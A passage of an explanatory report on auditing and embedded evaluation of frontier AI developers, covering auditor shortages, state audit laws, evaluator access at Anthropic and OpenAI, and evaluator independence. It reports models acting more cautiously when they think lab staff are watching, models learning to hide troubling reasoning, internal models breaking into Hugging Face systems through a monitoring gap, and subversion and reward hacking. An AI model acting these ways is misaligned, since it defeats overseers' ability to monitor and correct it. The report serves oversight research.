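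Governments find it even harder to hire and keep such people, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They suggest placing the supervising body partly outside government so that it can pay more than government salaries.

New auditors could come from several places:

- Universities have graduate students, postdocs and professors with many of the technical skills, who could take a supplementary course and work on audits part-time. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the field can grow fast enough without them.
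- Security companies already employ penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and could take on the information security part of an audit.
- Accounting and law firms know how to handle confidential evidence and write an opinion that others rely on, but would have to learn or buy in the AI expertise.

Much of the learning would have to happen on the job. Irwin warns that training may take longer than many people realise. Newcomers can learn to run a standard test much sooner than they can learn to judge whether it was the right one. Written procedures can help. Kim and colleagues developed a set of interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried these on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency, and also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method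 is usable and finds problems specific to each system. But neither tool resembles a frontier model, and the researchers call for larger and longer studies.

### How much of an audit AI can do

AI can probably take over much of the testing, as Anthropic's automated jailbreak finder suggests. An auditor could use similar systems to attack a model's safeguards, rerun a company's evaluations, search logs for gaps, or watch for changes in a deployed product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, as long as others can check the automation. They expect some savings, but add that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings.

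An automated auditor can run thousands of tests instead of dozens, but if a model can recognise it, the answers would still be unrepresentative. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, changed who a model thought it was talking to while keeping the task the same. Krywko reports that models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the person for an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

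An AI auditor could also be biased. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* argues that AI systems can fail much as captured human auditors do, without "lunch meetings, careers, or envelopes of cash". The obvious case is an audit firm that uses a developer's own model to examine that developer. Using a rival's model avoids the most direct conflict, but similarly trained models may share blind spots.

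Some audit work needs a person even when much of it is automated. In interviews, staff can reveal that people routinely ignore a written rule, but they may say so only to someone they trust. Somebody must also answer for the audit. Brundage and colleagues note that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. Automation is therefore likely to reduce the need for people who run tests more than the need for people who judge them, and the latter are scarcer. It could even worsen that shortage in the long run if juniors learn to judge tests by running them.

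### Demand set by law

Lawmakers are increasing demand for AI auditors faster than they are increasing the supply. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Irwin describes the requirement as fairly light because auditors check whether companies keep their own promises. A Massachusetts bill, still in conference between the two chambers in November, would go much further by requiring annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, though Irwin thinks it unlikely to pass this Congress.

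Some demand for auditors is more immediate. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

California has concentrated on the supply of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has staff with enough technical expertise, can identify suitable methods, and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Working groups that advise on standards must include AI safety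 experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. The bill does give developers one modest incentive to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider that an audit met a recognised standard, although this does not decide the case.

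The second law requires the agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, and people can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. SB 813 defines covered audits as those that assess controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registration mainly lets the public see who is auditing and binds auditors to rules of conduct. The state would judge competence through designation under SB 813, which auditors don't need in order to register.

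Both laws were weakened or delayed before they were signed. AB 1405 originally would have taken effect in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. This may attract auditors who hope to work for a developer later, which helps recruitment but harms independence. Earlier versions of SB 813 included a standards commission that was later removed (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". With two standards, the state could have asked for modest audits immediately and better ones as the profession grew.

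A developer choosing an auditor for Illinois in 2028 may have California's criteria to consult, if the agency meets its deadline, but the registry could still be a year away. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a Virginia commission is studying how to license AI auditors, and legislators should have a bill to consider in early 2027. A licensing law might help, but somebody would still have to write the tests and examine the applicants. In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that addresses the shortage of auditors. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some of the verification until enough private organisations exist.

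### Too few certifiers in Europe, too few audits in New York

In 2017 the European Union adopted stricter rules for medical devices, which required more certification than its certifiers could supply. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check them. Existing notified bodies had to qualify again under the new rules, and the first did so in January 2019, about twenty months after the regulation entered into force.

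In January 2023 the European Commission proposed postponing the deadlines. It had counted 8,120 applications from manufacturers as of the previous October. Notified bodies, then about three dozen, had issued 1,990 certificates, fewer than one for every four applications. Old certificates were due to run out by May 2024, so hospitals risked losing devices they already used. The EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, so a transition that lawmakers had planned to take a few years will take more than a decade. The shortage of certifiers was only part of the cause, since many manufacturers had also prepared poorly.

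Frontier AI has a handful of developers, so a queue of thousands should never form. The delay in qualifying certifiers is the closer parallel. An AI regulator that sets strict standards for auditors can expect to spend a year or two approving the first ones. If it has promised audits sooner, it will face pressure to postpone the mandate.

New York City's audit requirement, by contrast, did little to strain the supply of auditors. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an annual independent bias audit of software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. The central calculation is simple. The auditor divides the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Employers must publish a summary of the results.

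In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give job applicants. Some of the other 373 employers may not have used the kind of software the law covers. The law also gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their software counts, so an outsider can't tell an employer who is exempt from one who is ignoring the rules. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish.

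Enforcement did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The New York law is a weaker guide to frontier AI in one respect, because frontier developers are much easier to identify than employers that use hiring software. It still shows that the number of qualified auditors can be a misleading measure of success, since New York could have had enough qualified bias auditors while almost no job applicant benefited.

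### Growing without box-ticking

A shortage of auditors under a legal deadline creates a temptation to lower the standard until there are enough. Illinois seems more exposed to this than to a European-style queue for audits. A company facing a deadline will look for an audit it can get in time, and a new audit firm can offer a checklist long before it can offer an investigation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

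Vague standards make this easier. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) surveyed algorithm auditing and concluded that without clear practices and standards, a claim that a product has been audited is hard to verify and may even make harm worse. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that certificates for companies' environmental and social conduct risk becoming "cheap talk" because it is unclear what the auditor is checking.

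But precise standards can produce box-ticking too. Once companies know exactly what an auditor will measure, they can improve their results without improving safety. Brundage and colleagues add that standards usually take years to change, while AI changes within months. They would fix the goals of an audit and let the procedures vary, as financial regulators often do. Audits would then depend more on the auditor's judgement, and therefore on having good auditors.

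One proposal for increasing the supply of qualified auditors is a tiered accreditation programme. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialities such as alignment or biosecurity. Organisations could also be accredited, based on their staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do technical analysis in a limited role, which would add capacity sooner because university researchers could contribute to audits without first joining a new profession.

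Accreditation shows that auditors were competent when they applied. To find out whether they still do good work, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, fine firms and withdraw credentials. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access and comparing the conclusions. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) had already argued for a body to set standards, citing a gap between the principles of AI auditing and its practice.

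Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, responded to the White House accord by asking who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from a rule favouring accredited firms. Her question still merits consideration, but her commercial interest is a reason to give people from outside the auditing industry a large share of the seats on any oversight board, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. An oversight body would also need inspectors who understand frontier AI, so it would compete with audit firms for the same few people.

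Legal risk might sensibly lead an audit firm to refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where audits matter most. The firm is tiny compared with a developer, and one lawsuit over a critical finding could ruin it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited safe harbour for auditors who follow good practice, designed so that somebody still pays if the audited system causes harm.

They also want public reports, at least every quarter, on how much auditing the field can do and how good it is. This is the cheapest of their proposals and arguably the one to start with, because a legislature that knew the field's capacity could set its requirements to match. It might ask every frontier developer for an AAL-1 audit now, extend AAL-2 to the leading companies as accredited teams become available, and have public institutes cover part of the shortfall in capacity. Illinois's narrow audits could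 serve as a first step, as long as each published result includes a plain statement of how little the auditor could rule out.

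## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

What an auditor can rule out depends on what the developer lets the auditor examine, for how long, and with what freedom to publish. Access therefore has an object, which is the thing an evaluator may look at, and terms, which are the conditions on looking. The objects fall into five groups:

- **Models**, including unreleased ones and checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training.
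- **Training records**, such as the tasks a model practised on and the behaviour that earned it rewards.
- **Monitoring systems**, which scan the work of AI agents inside the company and flag anything suspicious.
- **Documents**, such as incident logs, board minutes and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough to use).
- **Staff**, whom evaluators may interview, join in meetings or follow in the company's messaging channels.

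Access terms also cover when a review happens and how long it lasts. Outside testers have had anywhere from no time before a release to more than 20 working days, and a short review leaves little time to fix a test that didn't work and run it again. The right to publish matters just as much, because findings that stay inside the company give outsiders no new reason to believe the company.

### What tests of a finished model miss

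For several years, outside testers mostly got access to a model and little else. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Testers typically send the model prompts through an external interface, much as a customer's software does, and study the replies.

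That is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can help someone design a weapon, but a poor way to find out whether a developer has its own AI agents under control. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Apollo had an interest in the answer because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the reasons are good.

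Some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. A test of the final version can come too late, as it would have in July 2026, when OpenAI models in internal testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Risk also depends on the procedures around a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI reported monitoring more than 99.9% of its traffic, yet the activity behind the Hugging Face incident fell into a gap in that monitoring. High overall coverage can still leave a gap where it does the most harm, and nobody can find such a gap by questioning the model.

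Apollo's remaining reason for embedding evaluators is evaluation awareness: a model may notice a test and change its behaviour. Transluce found that models answer slightly more cautiously, on average, when they think an AI lab employee is asking, which is mild evidence for this. The finding also suggests that embedding is not a complete remedy. An embedded evaluator looks more like a lab employee than an outside one does, so the model's answers may be no more natural. The advantage of embedding is that evaluators can read records of ordinary work, when nobody was testing the model.

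Training can also remove the signs an evaluator would look for. Research cited by Charnock and colleagues found that the rate at which o3 mentioned it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model can later learn to leave out troubling reasoning or phrase it innocently, and an evaluator who receives only the final version would then see nothing odd.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a step towards fuller access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI. They decided which non-public information METR could disclose, but METR didn't need their approval to publish its report. Apart from one visit to Anthropic, METR had to rely heavily on what the companies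 told it about their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, acknowledges that documents describe a system's intended design and offer limited insight into how it performs under stress.

### The seven design questions

Supporters of embedded assessment hope to close this gap by giving outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, listed seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle, and recommended an answer to each.

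| Question | Main options | Recommended answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach and do, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
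| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously, with flexible reviews as a stopgap |
| When does it take place? | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Terms on all four, agreed in advance, with reasons for any refusal of access |
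| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights for the developer |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Charnock and colleagues call these answers a starting point and would later add a government body for grave concerns that a company leaves unresolved.

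In an assessment of model alignment, evaluators would test checkpoints during training, sample the training tasks for any that reward bad behaviour, and try to break a new alignment technique before the developer relies on it. They would also ask the developer's researchers whether current techniques will still work on models three, six and twelve months away, and whether replacements will be ready in time. The researchers could only forecast the answers, but they are the people best placed to do so.

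Giving outside evaluators the same access as the company's own staff is a useful rule because nobody can list in advance everything an investigation will need. Under this rule, evaluators don't have to argue that a document is necessary if the company's own risk team can open it. Evaluators need several kinds of evidence because each has a weakness. For example, staff know things that nobody wrote down, but they may censor themselves in front of an outsider or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the outsider can't see.

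The main argument for continuous assessment is that internal systems change quickly. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may also pick a time when it expects good results, while a fixed schedule gives it time to prepare. Unannounced inspections, which international nuclear inspectors use, avoid both problems, but an AI developer would struggle to arrange vetting and secure laptops without notice. Another option is to station evaluators at the developer permanently. The United States already keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and a continuous presence at its largest banks. However, residents may grow too close to their hosts, and few AI evaluation organizations have enough staff to rotate them.

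### What access costs a developer

Developers have reason to hesitate to let outside evaluators work on site, because evaluators there overhear conversations and learn how engineers approach a problem, and redaction cannot remove that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, activity logs, separate rooms, checks on material leaving the site, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival.

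Legal risk is harder to limit. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court might do the same with an evaluator's findings. As long as assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, so the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but readers who knew about it would probably assume the findings were bad whenever a company used it.

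Hosting evaluators also takes time from engineering, security and legal staff, though much of the work resembles onboarding a new employee. The burden is probably heavier for the evaluators, because so few organisations can do the job. Developers should weigh these burdens against the harm an incident could do. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", although nobody can say whether an embedded team would have prevented the incident.

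### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place at Anthropic in March 2026. METR (2026) sent only one staff member, David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

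The result supports letting outside evaluators work inside the company. METR described some of the weaknesses as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed one of them less than 24 hours after METR identified it. But METR's public account doesn't mention any check of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. It also doesn't describe a formal way to escalate a concern if Anthropic had refused to fix something, so the quick repair depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

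METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI in July and August to investigate how the models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to let them address limitations in earlier versions of their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 in computing.

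The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing around 10% of the agents' activity. The transcripts can still show that an agent did something, but the missing activity makes it hard to conclude that no agent did anything worse. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. The published report explains these limits and how much the redactions matter. Charnock and colleagues consider the report a useful precedent for detailed disclosure.

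### METR's wider access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

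Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

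*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

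METR published two pieces of high-access work on November 5. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much weaker grounds for disagreeing.

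The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could accelerate other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in the October announcement.

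Anthropic's explanation is believable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would interest every competitor. Readers still have to take the central judgement on trust, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR was allowed to warn readers that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore have more confidence in the report than if the same passages had been removed silently, which would have made it look more complete.

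### OpenAI's four assessors

Before choosing outside assessors, OpenAI set out four priority areas and seven principles for them, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, September 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

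Apollo's assignment is the most fully described. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with three in METR's March visit to Anthropic. They will investigate subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess:

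1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The fourth claim partly supports the second and third. If models can hide such reasoning, clean tests and logs are weaker evidence that they never attempted subversion.

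METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). It will set its own priorities within the agreed access, which includes checkpoints and monitoring records. There is also a preliminary agreement for a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Such work may still make models safer, but it gives outsiders less to rely on than an assessment written for them.

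*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). The team will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and to the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will document its working conditions under the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

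Transluce can examine OpenAI's internal-only models, which outsiders most need to know about, but it isn't allowed to publish results about them. Its public report will cover only released models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee. So the people with authority over OpenAI may learn about a problem with an internal model from Transluce while the public doesn't.

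Apollo Research will publish two reports under its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and what it could not assess. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the agreement.

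The rule for interviews is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a team routinely ignores one kind of alarm, Apollo would have to find the pattern in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

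The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company. But a request for attestation could reveal who talked. The terms on contact add to this problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management might well stay silent as a result, though one with a routine explanation won't mind.

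### How the arrangements compare with the pledges

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors at OpenAI had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None has access to the company's internal Slack. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no access to Slack.

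OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome the valuable work credible assessors are doing, which nobody forced OpenAI to allow, and should also say clearly that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the programme fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention the pledge. He suspects OpenAI is retreating from the pledge, but hopes the pilot will be a step towards fulfilling it.

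The critics are right on the narrow point that OpenAI has not kept the promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what its chief executive described, at least in tools, desks and contact with staff, although the November redactions show that evaluators may not be free to publish the evidence they see. OpenAI's defence has some merit on timing, since Anthropic's programme began with one visitor for three weeks and Apollo's team at OpenAI is already much larger.

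Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that, even with access, embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, which should provide more evidence about OpenAI's intentions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details.

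## Evaluator independence

An evaluator is independent when the interests of the party under evaluation do not affect its choice of method, findings or publication. Transluce, for example, will probably be finishing its report on OpenAI's tests while OpenAI decides how much to show Transluce in the follow-up assessment. There is no sign that this pressure will soften the report, but readers can't rule it out.

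Independence is different from competence and access. A retired judge with no ties to the AI industry would be independent, but probably couldn't tell whether a deception test was valid. A developer's own risk team has the skills and can open almost any file, but its members work for the company. Seeking more competence or access can also reduce independence, because many of the people who best understand frontier training learned it at a frontier developer, and a developer that grants access can withdraw it.

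### The parts of independence

Independence can fail in at least seven ways:

- Ownership: the evaluator or its staff hold shares in the developer, or a developer owns part of the evaluator.
- Payment: the developer pays for the work and could pay less, or stop, after a bad report.
- Selection: the developer chooses the evaluator or can veto its staff.
- Future access: the developer can decline to invite the evaluator back.
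- Personal ties: evaluators used to work for the developer, hope to work there, or have friends and relatives there.
- Control of method: the developer decides which tests evaluators run or which records they use.
- Control of publication: the developer can remove or delay findings.

A lack of independence in just one respect can be enough to make an evaluation unreliable to outsiders. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was all done under non-disclosure agreements and should not be considered an audit. The tests may have been excellent and the testers impartial, but outsiders had little to rely on because METR could not freely report what it found.

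A developer's control over an evaluator's method can be hard to distinguish from a lack of access, as in METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a letter to OpenAI soon afterwards, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that new reporting and research suggested that the company "may have limited" the investigation. METR and Redwood had listed many of the limits themselves, so the open question is why the limits existed. A company may withhold a record to protect a customer or to avoid embarrassment, and only the second reason compromises independence. Since outsiders can't see the motive, they need to know what the evaluator asked for, what the developer refused and what reason it gave.

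### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced a system that required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Formal safeguards required auditors to requalify every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for inaccurate reports.

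The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some audits reportedly sold for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At these prices, auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

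1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

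Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new rules cut such false passes by 80%, to about 6%. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. The largest reductions came at the dirtiest plants, which were at greatest risk of punishment by the regulator.

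Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, so an evaluator's assurance that its staff have integrity, even if sincere, is weak evidence of independence.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because they were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support each other. Higher pay alone would leave plants free to offer side payments, and with back-checks alone, auditors hired by plants would still want a reputation for leniency. They also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

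### From factories to frontier models

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Back-checks require something that can be measured twice, which some parts of an AI assessment lack. In Gujarat, two teams could sample the same chimney with the same technology, typically within about ten days. A second team could likewise rerun a random fifth of an AI evaluator's tests on the same version of a model. But a judgement that the risk of sabotage is low does not rest on an instrument reading, and two honest teams could disagree about it. Paying evaluators for accuracy would work only for the parts of an assessment that a second team can repeat.

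Random assignment is also less useful in a small market. The first year of the trial involved 42 audit firms, whereas OpenAI's pilot has four assessors with different specialities. A random draw could easily assign a group that mainly studies the internal workings of models to review a monitoring system.

Commercial pressure on AI evaluators also takes a different form for now. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Pressure on an unpaid evaluator would come from donors and from the company's control over access, which the Gujarat trial did not examine. Fees will matter more once companies start shopping for the annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028. A low price could then be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. If a limited audit at AAL-1 costs at least $300,000 to do properly, a firm that offers one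 for $50,000 is probably skipping some of the work.

Credit ratings, which rely on judgements instead of readings, provide further evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one of which charged the companies it rated while the other charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake. This evidence is correlational, but AI safety assessments are more like credit ratings than chimney samples.

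### AEF-1 and the five conditions

AI evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a 19-page standard with a checklist for evaluators to complete. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially. It requires evaluators to disclose other ties. For example, they must reveal a competitor's shareholding and state whether any of their staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors.

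In September 2026, after several chief executives had endorsed embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Frontier companies do not own or govern them or give them other significant business, and no reward depends on their findings.
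2. Each company hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and evaluators may report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect a few critical interests, within a time limit, and must let evaluators speak to the board unfiltered.
4. Companies do not retaliate for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that they can expect to survive such conclusions.
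5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

More than 200 people had signed the letter by the time Transluce compiled its page. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of Transluce, METR and other organisations that would gain work if companies hosted more evaluators. Their interest in gaining work doesn't make the conditions wrong, and these organisations could lose work by insisting on them.

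Transluce's pilot with OpenAI falls short of the third and fifth of the Forum's minimum conditions, and OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information. Transluce disclosed all of this, and an evaluator that refused every imperfect offer might get no access. But because Transluce chairs the Forum, other developers may conclude from the pilot that the minimum is negotiable.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

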